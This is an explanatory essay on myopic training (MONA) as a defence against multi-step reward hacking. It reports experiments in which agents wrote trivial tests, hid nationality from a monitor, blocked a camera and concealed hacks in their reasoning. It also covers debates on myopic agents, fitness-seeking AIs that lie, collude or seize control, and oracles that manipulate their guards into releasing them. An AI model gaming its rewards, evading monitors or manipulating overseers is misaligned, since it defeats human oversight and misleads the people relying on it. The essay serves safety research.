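In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward depended on the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Under ordinary training, this reward also reinforced how the agent wrote the tests, so the agent could gain by making them easy.

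After about 500 training steps, it did so consistently. When asked to sort a list of numbers, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function instead.

Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. MONA doesn't try to maximize total reward, so its lower score was almost guaranteed, but its better code was not. This result shows that a restriction can lower an agent's score on the developer's own measure while making the agent more useful.

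The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions, which left room for improvement. Without that instruction, the agent still learned to hack under ordinary training but learned nothing new under MONA. The MONA agents may therefore have been recovering a skill the model already had rather than learning one.

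In the second task, the agent judged invented loan applications without taking nationality into account. It first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, and a monitor deducted reward for any reference to it. The agent then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten version. The researchers biased the data so that the applicant's cash flow matched the supposedly correct decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. The agent earned +1 for making that decision and −1 otherwise, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

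The ordinary agents scored above this limit while the monitor found almost nothing to penalize, because they had learned to pass the information along in a form the monitor didn't detect. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, and the agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored close to the limit, and the same change had little effect on their scores. An employer who wanted fair decisions would prefer their lower score.

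A mistake in one experiment complicates the result. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent gained from mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began. The penalty was therefore not the main cause of the concealment. MONA removed the benefit that the later decision gave to a disguised rewrite.

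The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes more than two steps. An agent on a 4×4 grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes in and score twice. The approval came from the calculated value of a policy that does the task as intended, sometimes with random errors added to imitate a poor overseer.

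With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent learned the intended behaviour. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When the horizon was short, errors in the approval made the agent more likely to fail at the task, but even with large errors, some horizon still gave good performance without hacking. The researchers also trained agents that always hacked at first, and MONA taught them to stop. Without this test, a method might look safe only because its agents never came across the hack.

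Farquhar and colleagues also built a task that gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hints in their messages, but went back to bidding up to their limits, as MONA agents did. Ordinary training doesn't always teach agents a profitable multi-step hack, and MONA adds no protection when it doesn't.

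### Choosing the horizon and the step

A developer can make a MONA agent more capable, and usually less safe, by lengthening its horizon. With a horizon of M steps, each action's reward is the sum of the next M immediate rewards, plus the overseer's approval of the state after those steps. Rewards beyond the horizon don't count directly, whereas a discount factor reduces their weight gradually.

In the mug shop, a two-day horizon would count both the $20 spent on Monday and the $50 earned on Tuesday, so the owner would have to predict only Wednesday's $50. But that horizon is also long enough for the agent to learn the fake-review scheme. Lengthening the horizon leaves the overseer less to predict but also gives her less protection. In a version of Camera Dropbox where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, the researchers could safely use longer horizons because the hack took longer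 to produce reward. In a real job, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes, so a developer has to guess cautiously.

A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a one-step agent happens to choose a path worth 91 in total, while a two-step agent takes the other path because it detects an attractive reward there, and ends up with −91. Only a horizon that covers the whole task guarantees the highest measured reward.

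The size of a step matters in the same way. If a step is a whole day, the agent can carry out the fake-review scheme within it, and MONA treats the scheme as one action. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, the safe size might be extremely small, and nobody knows how much performance would be lost at that size.

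### Six ways to construct approval

The overseer also has to decide how to arrive at her approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six methods, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer sets approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| She predicts how well she could finish the task herself after this action | The agent learns only steps that she could follow up |
| She predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without watching it do so | The agent learns only steps whose value she can see |
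| She asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and not mention that it is one |
| She finishes the task herself, usually in a simulation, and uses the result | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack without noticing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and she uses the result | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulation |
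| The agent finishes the task in the real world, and she uses the result | This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to often be the right choice, because judging a plan is usually easier than thinking of one and carrying it out. They used it in their main experiments. For methods further down the table, approval depends more on actual outcomes, so the agent can learn strategies, good and bad, that the overseer wouldn't have thought of.

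Reward hacking came back in an experiment with the loan task that used the seemingly sensible method of judging each step by its real results. Instead of having a model rate each rewritten application, the researchers gave the application to a frozen copy of Gemini, which training didn't change. The frozen copy made the loan decision, and its score became the approval. The agent still had a one-step horizon and could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to write in a way that led the frozen model to treat applicants differently by nationality.

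### Replacing perfect approval with learned approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a perfect solution to the task, which no real overseer would have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the difference between the two was the agent's reward.

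| Training | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original researchers released, and only the last is a new result. In the table, learned approval keeps all of the safety and loses almost all of the performance, but Heath trained the new agents for only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The best agent, trained for 1,536 steps, neither hacked nor did the job in about 88% of episodes. It could hardly push a box into a hole, so it was probably too weak to block the camera first.

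Heath accepts that with more training, the agent might learn the job or might learn to exploit mistakes in the classifiers. Most settings had only one run, so chance may explain some of the differences between them. The experiment shows that a developer can't assume a learned overseer will be as useful as a perfect one. It provides very little evidence of how much performance would be lost after full training, or whether the safety would last.

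### Does the overseer have to predict the consequences?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training requires far too much of the overseer. Rohin Shah, later the senior researcher on MONA, defended myopic training.

Suppose the shop agent emails a supplier to ask for a discount. In ordinary training, the owner can wait to reward the agent until a good reply arrives, and the training algorithm then assigns some of the credit to the email. In myopic training, she has to decide how good the email is before the supplier replies. Ngo's larger example was AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its designers only had to recognize a win. Ngo thought the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move before they could train it.

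Shah replied that somebody has to predict whether an action will be good, because nobody can wait a hundred years to find out. If people can't yet trust the agent to pursue the right goals, the overseer should do the predicting, perhaps with the agent's help. This reply is strong for very long projects but weaker for the email, where the answer may come within the hour.

Ngo also doubted that the extra effort bought any safety. For any set of approval scores, a designer can write an ordinary reward function that makes the same actions optimal:

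R(s, a, s′) = approval(s, a) − γ × max approval(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the last term is the highest score available there. In the mug shop, with γ at 1, restocking on Monday has a total score of 80, and the best score available on Tuesday is 100. The formula gives 80 − 100 = −20, which is what the agent spent. Ngo concluded that an agent has as much reason to plan ahead under either kind of training. Shah agreed that the two are equivalent in this sense, but saw no point in the conversion. The agent can already see from the approval scores which action deserves credit, and after the conversion it has to work that out again.

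Shah thought the main advantage of approval was that small mistakes in it do less harm than small mistakes in an ordinary reward function. If the owner slightly overrates one kind of email, the agent sends too many of those emails, whereas an agent whose reward function counts takings but not refunds can build a long and damaging plan around the omission. Shah's example was a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race, behavior that a person judging each move would not have approved.

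Ngo answered that the overseer's mistakes may not be isolated. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, is persuaded by the propaganda in her own prediction, and so rewards the paragraph more highly. Ngo argued that if her predictions are too vague to contain persuasive propaganda, they will also be too vague for engineering, where she might have to know months in advance which nuts and bolts a rocket needs.

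The two eventually agreed that they differed on whether people can judge an action well without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they often can. Most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, and he doubted that they reach this view by predicting outcomes. He also assumed that the overseer is more capable than the agent, for example a person working with several AI assistants. If the agent is more capable than its overseer, he didn't expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary training.

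The MONA experiments give both Shah and Ngo some support. In the programming task, the scorer checked only whether the tests were correct, without predicting what code the agent would write next, and the agent still learned to program well. Shah's view seems right for work where people already know what a good step looks like. But Shah had also once suggested that the overseer could watch a whole episode before approving each action in it. Ngo objected that this would allow multi-step manipulation again, and the experiment with the frozen loan model supports his objection.

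In the discount email example, the owner could study the replies to past emails before she judges new ones. That would make her a better overseer without rewarding any email for the reply it gets. It would also let some outcomes gradually influence what she approves. If false claims get good replies and she never learns they were false, she may come to approve of emails that contain them.

### The cost of surprising strategies

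In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a MONA agent would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because an overseer who thinks a move is a mistake won't approve of it. They describe MONA as confining an agent to strategies that its overseer understands.

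Losing strategies that the overseer doesn't understand matters more when the developer can trust the reward. In Go the rules define winning exactly, so a strategy that wins is good even if it baffles the overseer. In a business, a baffling strategy that raises the score might be a discovery, or it might be a harmful trick such as withholding refunds. MONA gives up both when the overseer can't tell them apart. A drug company might lose its best new idea this way, but a mug shop probably has few brilliant, unexpected strategies to discover.

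Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train the systems of early 2025 with MONA. Agents were too weak, and the stakes too low, to justify the loss of performance, and developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking. The researchers recommended better monitoring first, except for anyone who can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

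### Punishing the hacks that people can see

Monitoring becomes less reliable when a developer also trains the agent on what the monitor finds. Suppose breaking a safety rule gains the shop agent 10 points, but it loses 40 if the monitor notices. If the monitor catches half of all violations, breaking the rule changes the agent's score by 10 − 20 = −10 on average, so training teaches it to obey. But if the agent finds a way to break the rule that the monitor catches only one time in ten, the average change is 10 − 4 = +6, and training reinforces both the violation and the concealment. Baum (2026) analyses such incentives in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* and concludes that more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor.

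Google found evidence of this in one of its own training runs, in which it had accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's reasoning, the working it produces before an answer. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to safety for that model.

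If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start (11 silent), there were 126 at the end (46 silent). A developer who counted only the words would have seen a large improvement. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change. Both comparisons were research-scale. The run with the penalty was small and didn't produce a model Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

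MONA would not necessarily have prevented this. If the model's reasoning and its solution belong to the same step, one reward reinforces both, and a silent hack that earns a high reward is still a single-step hack. A developer could treat the reasoning as a separate step, like the rewritten application in the loan task, so that the solution's reward never reinforces it. The model would then have less incentive to disguise its reasoning, but it would also stop learning which ways of reasoning lead to correct solutions, except where the overseer can recognize them.

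## Does short-sighted training produce a short-sighted agent?

Myopic training doesn't necessarily produce a short-sighted agent. It determines which rewards reinforce an action, whereas an agent has myopic cognition if it doesn't care about or plan for later consequences when it chooses. Ngo and Shah disagreed about how much safety myopic training adds, but they agreed that it need not produce myopic cognition. Shah thought it particularly unlikely to do so in a generally intelligent system, and he didn't count myopic cognition among the main benefits of myopic training.

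Training adjusts an agent based on what it does, and different motives can lead to the same action. Suppose the mug shop's owner approves of restocking on Monday because she expects good sales. One agent restocks because it wants her approval that day. Another restocks because it wants the shop to be making a lot of money next year. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either motive. The second agent would lose reward if it gave up approval today for a benefit next year, and enough such choices might train the long-term goal away. But if those choices never come up during training, the goal can survive, and the agent might later act on it, for example by stopping the owner from selling the shop.

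### Selection by an outer loop

Developers can also reward foresight by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can change the data they will see later, such as a news recommender that makes its readers' tastes easier to predict. In one of their tests, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

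| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the agent's reward in the current round and subtracts 1 in the next. An agent that always defects receives −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates receives 0. With the discount factor set to 0, a one-step learner should defect, and the basic learners nearly always did.

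The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still learned only from its immediate reward. But learners that happened to cooperate scored higher, so the outer loop copied them, and large populations often ended up cooperating. Results were similar in a prediction task where a learner could make a bad guess about one number, adding at least 0.25 to its expected squared error, to make another number easier to predict on the next step.

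An agent can sometimes keep cooperating without an outer loop. When Krueger and colleagues tried this using Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect. But this agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly received −1/2 for defecting twice in a row and 0 for cooperating twice in a row, which can make the two moves look about equally good.

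The proposed remedy, context swapping, trains several learners in several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive collects the benefit, so cooperators no longer outscore the rest. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was in groups of ten with an outer loop that acted after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

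Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news service where the articles readers see change their interests and their loyalty. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The researchers built this influence into the simulation, so the result is little evidence of how strong it is among real readers. Worryingly, though, population-based training increased the influence without any change to the recommender's own objective.

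A developer could easily add such a loop without noticing. Suppose the mug shop's owner trains twenty agents on one-day rewards, lets each run a shop for a month, and keeps copying the ones that earn the most. She will favour agents that restock, but also agents that set up the fake-review scheme. She could compare the agents only on their one-day rewards, but then she would lose a month of evidence about which one runs a shop best.

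### Looking ahead within a text

Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in existing text. Predicting well sometimes requires looking ahead, even though this objective seems short-sighted. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a discussion of research by Anthropic, gives the example of answering a question with "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", a model needs some idea of the word after it.

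The usual training method also rewards preparation in a less obvious way. When a model predicts the tenth token of a text, it can reuse calculations it made at the first nine. If it gets the tenth token wrong, training adjusts those earlier calculations too. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use the term "pre-caching" for calculations that a model makes only because they will be useful later. They use "breadcrumbs" for the alternative, in which whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. To measure the difference, they trained some models myopically, so that an error at one token could not adjust the calculations at earlier tokens.

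In an artificial task that called for preparation, the error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. On ordinary text, the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training (lower is better). A model that could see only the latest token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. But preparation became more important as models grew to 2.8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards, so myopic training may reduce a modern model's performance more.

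Researchers at Anthropic found a more striking case of planning in 2025, which *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Internal activity representing "rabbit" was already present at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model often wrote a different line ending in "habit". The planned word had also influenced the words before it.

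Newer studies differ on how common this is. Maar and colleagues report planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They altered each model's internal activity near the end of the first line, which generally changed the rhyme in the second. They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and found that models filled the gap with the right rhyme more often than chance.

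Hanna and Ameisen (2026) apply a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes both a later word and the words that prepare for it. In the Qwen-3 family, only models with at least 14 billion parameters reliably chose "an" to prepare for a word like "accountant". When writing couplets, the larger models often chose a rhyme in advance but rarely adapted the rest of the line to suit it.

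Part of the disagreement may come from where researchers look for the plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in large models from three families. But replacing that activity substantially changed the rhyme in only one of them, Gemma-3-27B, where it worked up to 63% of the time. The other models kept referring back to the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues often altered activity at that word, so they may have changed what the model was rhyming with rather than a plan it had already made.

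Hanna and Ameisen suggest that later training with reinforcement learning could increase the pressure to plan. In next-token training, the next word comes from the document whatever the model predicted, so the model gains nothing by steering the text towards an easy ending. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, and a bad early word can spoil the rest of an answer. Some researchers also deliberately train models to look further ahead. *LightMTP* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to predict a summary of several future tokens as well as the next one. The method adds at most 1% more parameters and, in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, keeps general language performance at the level of ordinary training.

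### Caring about what happens after the text

Planning ahead within a text doesn't require goals about what happens after it. A chess program looks many moves ahead but has no goals beyond the game, and a language model that plans a rhyme in advance may have no goals about who reads the poem.

To tell the two apart, a researcher could let a model affect the future by accepting a slightly lower current score. Suppose the shop agent writes a report each evening and earns up to 10 points for accuracy. It could exaggerate its success to persuade the owner to keep it for another year, but it would lose a point. In half of the trials, the researcher tells the agent that the owner will read the report. In the other half, the researcher says that a program will score the report and delete it. An agent that optimizes only its current score should write the same report in both cases, however carefully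 it plans each sentence. If it exaggerates much more often when the owner will read the report, it is probably giving up points to influence what happens later.

Failing this test would be stronger evidence than passing it. A far-sighted agent might behave well because it suspects a test, or because another year in the shop isn't one of its goals. Researchers would need to make the situation believable and vary both the future benefit and what the agent gives up to get it. Even a clear failure wouldn't show why the agent cares about the future benefit. It might be imitating how people write when they want to keep their jobs, though the owner would get a misleading report either way.

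### Can a myopic agent do far-sighted work?

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2021) argued for building an agent that can reason about the distant future but cares only about its next action. ("Prosaic" alignment means aligning AI systems built with roughly current methods.) His main example is an agent that aims to imitate HCH, a hypothetical arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH would be too inefficient to run directly, so the agent would work out what HCH would answer.

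If someone asks this agent how to cure a disease, it may have to reason about years of research, but only to give the answer HCH would give. Hubinger argued that such an agent would have no reason to deceive people, as long as HCH wouldn't deceive them. He pointed to a proof by Alex Turner that instrumental convergence disappears when a goal concerns an agent's actions and observations rather than the state of the world. He also thought an optimizer that cares only about its next action was a simple enough idea for researchers to define precisely.

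Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who is far more pessimistic about such plans, replied that this was the "cat-belling problem", after the fable in which mice agree to put a bell on the cat but none of them can do it. His example was designing a system of tiny machines whose effects unfold over hours and days. Something has to reason about those effects to produce a design that works. In his view, the task itself requires far-sighted reasoning, so describing the system's goal or its parts as myopic doesn't help.

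The commenter dxu, trying to represent Yudkowsky's view, put the objection as a dilemma. If the agent imitates a far-sighted process poorly, it will miss the reasoning that makes the process useful. If it imitates the process well, it will also copy any tendency to deceive, because deception comes from the same kind of reasoning about consequences. Separating good strategies from bad ones would then be as hard as the whole alignment problem.

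Hubinger answered that developers should not choose a deceptive process to imitate. But then much of the safety comes from the process being imitated, and dxu asked what myopia was adding. Another commenter, Edouard Harris, had already suggested an answer. Suppose people trust a man called Bob and train an AI to copy him, so that the copy can do a million years of his thinking in one year. The copy still reasons about consequences as Bob does. Myopic training is meant to keep the copying process from adding long-term goals that Bob doesn't have.

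Yudkowsky expected imitations of Bob to be imperfect, and to become deadly if people scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. He thought faithful copies would arrive many years too late, because someone would already have built dangerous AI by an easier route. Hubinger agreed that a model that merely behaves like Bob would not be safe to scale up. He wanted a model that is really trying to imitate a safe process, and he expected such a model to be harder to train than to describe.

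So both sides accepted that a useful agent must understand long-term consequences. They disagreed about whether such an agent can have a goal limited to its next action. Hubinger seems right that this is possible in principle, since a commentator can predict a chess player's next move by thinking ten moves ahead without caring who wins. But the possibility of such an agent is weak evidence that training will produce one. The commenter TekhneMakre argued that an agent able to reason about distant consequences would, by default, start pursuing some of them. Hubinger agreed that this would happen by default, but not that it had to.

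His proposal might also limit performance. He conceded that an imitation of HCH would probably not be capable enough for the most important tasks, and suggested giving the agent a more powerful myopic goal. One option was to find the hypothesis that best fits both HCH's judgement of what is plausible and the available data. He thought this goal would be safe for a myopic agent to pursue, but not for a far-sighted one. Making the agent more capable in this way therefore makes it more important that the agent really is myopic.

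### Agents that only want to score well

An agent with short-sighted motives could still be dangerous. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 analysis by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers AI systems that mainly want to do well in training and evaluation. Some would want high reward for the current episode, some would want training to reinforce their current action, and others would want to be deployed. The analysis treats current systems' habit of cheating on tests as an early, partly incoherent sign of such motives, and calls its own forecasts speculative.

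Most of these motives are safer than a long-term desire for power. People could easily satisfy many fitness-seekers, for example by promising a high score. Different copies would also have less reason to work together. If one copy wants reward only for itself, it may readily report another copy's misconduct, which could make it a useful monitor. Since an agent that cares only about the current task can't wait years for a better opportunity, developers would probably notice misbehaviour early. An agent that wants to stay deployed is an exception, because it has a reason to hide its faults.

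The most immediate risk is bad work that looks good. A fitness-seeker tries to do well only in ways that someone might check. The mug shop's agent might write a convincing sales forecast with no research behind it, because the owner will score it before she learns that it is wrong. Redwood Research is particularly concerned about AI systems that do safety research, where errors are hard to detect. Poor work might slow safety research more than research on making AI more capable, which is easier to check by experiment. This would be a serious loss of performance, even if the agent scored well on every measure its developers use.

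Short-sighted motives may also not last. An agent that wants reward may be deployed in a job where nobody assigns any, and it is unclear what it would then try to do. It might also lie to hide one mistake and then need more lies to cover up the first. If even one copy adopts a long-term goal, it has a reason to spread that goal through shared notes, messages or code, while copies that care only about today's reward have little reason to spread theirs. Tests at the start of deployment could therefore miss a goal that becomes common later. Redwood Research recommends limiting hidden communication between copies and continuing to test them during deployment.

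Because fitness-seekers are easy to satisfy, there is another risk that someone other than the developer will offer them a reward. A thief could promise the shop agent a perfect score in exchange for the owner's passwords. An extremely capable agent might also decide that the surest way to protect its score is to take control from the people who assign it, even if they would have given it a high score anyway.

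The danger depends partly on how much work the agent treats as a single task. If developers train the agent during real use and reward each action for its contribution to the success of a whole deployment, the agent may treat the deployment as one long episode and coordinate its actions across it. Developers could instead divide a large project among many agents with small, separate jobs, so that none gains much by seizing control. Redwood Research expects those agents to collaborate less well, much as a bureaucracy loses efficiency when it splits work among many departments.

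## How much can an AI do if it only answers questions?

Developers who can't be sure of an AI system's goals can still limit what it can do. An oracle, which only answers questions, has about the strictest limit on actuators that still leaves a system of any use. It can't pay a supplier, edit a website or copy itself to another machine. If the owner of the mug shop had an oracle instead of an agent, she would ask it what to order and then place the order herself.

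### An answer is also an action

An oracle is attractive because people keep control of everything except its answers, which they can check or ignore. A highly capable AI that acts freely, by contrast, could steer the future towards whatever flawed goals it has, and *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) notes that solving this problem in general has proved harder than expected. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous".

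The basic objection is that people act on answers. If the owner always follows the oracle's advice about suppliers, the oracle in effect decides how to spend her money. An oracle with goals of its own could choose answers for their effect on her. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest that it might feign benevolence, offer bribes, or give answers whose subtle effects eventually lead to its release. They mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. (Games between people are weak evidence about AI systems, but they do suggest that text alone can change a guard's mind.)

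An oracle that optimizes only for accuracy can also cause trouble, since one way to be accurate is to make predictions that come true because people believe them.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst. Their imagined oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and cares only about reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, after which it could collect as much reward as it liked. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, takes away the gain from doing so:

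1. The owner asks for a number that she will know later, such as next month's mug sales, and the oracle records a prediction.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the prediction. Suppose it does so 1% of the time.
3. In the other 99% of cases, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then does the owner read the prediction.
4. In the 1% of cases, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the month's sales and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

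The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the device hides the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, F is the true number and o is the prediction. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets its highest expected score by reporting the average it really expects. One such rule is −(F − o)². If sales will be either 80 or 120, with equal probability, a prediction of 100 has an expected score of −400 and a prediction of 120 has one of −800.

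This oracle gains nothing by persuading its owner to release it, because it can earn reward only when she never sees its answer. However, the design assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer.

If each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden from the owner, only one question in 100 yields a training signal. A thousand training examples would take 100,000 questions, and the owner would never see 1,000 of the answers. Raising the chance to 10% cuts the number of questions to 10,000, but 1,000 answers are still hidden, which is now one in ten. Asking questions in batches helps, because the scorer can mark every answer in a hidden batch.

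The answers also predict what would happen if nobody read them. To show the effect, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. A company's profit stayed at its original value if nobody saw the prediction. If the prediction was public, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of the original value plus 60% of the predicted one. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones.

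The counterfactual oracle gives up this accuracy to avoid being rewarded for influencing the outcomes it predicts. An oracle that earned reward for public predictions could predict a profit of 10.5 for the same company. Publishing that prediction would make the profit 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, so the oracle would get a perfect score for inflating it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can use to stop those risks from coming true. If the oracle predicts that the shop will run out of mugs on Friday, the owner orders more and the shop doesn't run out. The same paper proposes a version in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so users still see every real answer.

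A counterfactual oracle can't usefully answer a question unless a machine can score the answer while it stays hidden. For example, it can usefully say whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody will test the treatment even when nobody has read the answer. It is also badly suited to questions about what will happen if people follow its advice, because it is rewarded only when nobody receives that advice. When an answer is hidden, the owner can't put the same question to a second oracle either, because the first might predict a world in which she reads the second one's answer.

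### The low-bandwidth oracle

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, people read every answer, but the oracle can only choose from a list of answers they have judged safe. Choosing one of n answers conveys at most log₂(n) bits of information, which is 1 bit for yes or no, 4.7 bits for a choice among 26 companies, and 10 bits for a choice among 1,024 options. Even 10 bits gives the oracle very little room to manipulate anyone, compared with the 16,000 bits in a 2,000-character page at the usual 8 bits per character.

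Every question can now produce a training signal. If the owner asks which of 26 shares will do best this week, she can reward the oracle with (26 − rank)/25, which gives 1 for the best share, 0.96 for the second best and 0 for the worst. The reward can even depend on personal judgement. A charity could ask which research project on a list to fund, also pay for a second project picked at random, and reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out.

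This oracle can only answer questions whose possible answers people can list in advance, so it can't write a proof, explain a failure or invent a molecule. It also works badly for some short questions. For example, if investors buy whichever share the oracle names, their buying can turn an unlikely winner into a likely one, and the oracle then determines the result instead of predicting it.

Users could build a long answer from short ones, but the combined answer can be dangerous. Suppose the longest message known to be safe is 5 bits, and a question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. Users could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. But if they can check only the complete answer, each oracle has an incentive to supply half of a harmful message.

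A single oracle that cares about later questions could do the same thing alone, so the design requires an oracle that cares only about the current question. The boxed myopic agent needs a similar limit. Neither design solves the problem that short-sighted training doesn't guarantee short-sighted motives.

### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a less severe restriction in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organization that worked on AI risk. One of his objections, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether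 to take it.

Karnofsky's tool goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes by the user's criteria and reports the best action. An agent could follow the same steps and then carry the action out. In principle, then, using a tool instead of an agent only adds the time a person needs to read the recommendation and act on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* classed tool AIs as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", and they share the main problem of oracles. Unlike a driver, who can see roughly what a route involves, someone who approves a plan with thousands of steps for curing a disease can't see what each step will do. It also takes very little programming to replace "report the best action" with "do it", so the safety of a tool depends on everyone who has a copy not making that change.

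A tool might even recommend that its user turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that looks for the best plan within its user's resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by Veedrac, argues more generally that a system can be dangerous because its answers are so effective, even if it doesn't want anything. Suppose the mug shop's owner asks for the best way to double her profits. The answer might be a short program that repeatedly asks the tool what to do next and does it, and she would create an agent by running it.

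This argument shows that lacking goals is not enough to make an AI safe, but it depends on a person running a plan she doesn't understand. She could refuse, or tell the tool to exclude such plans. Either way she gives up some performance, because the plans she understands may not be the best ones.

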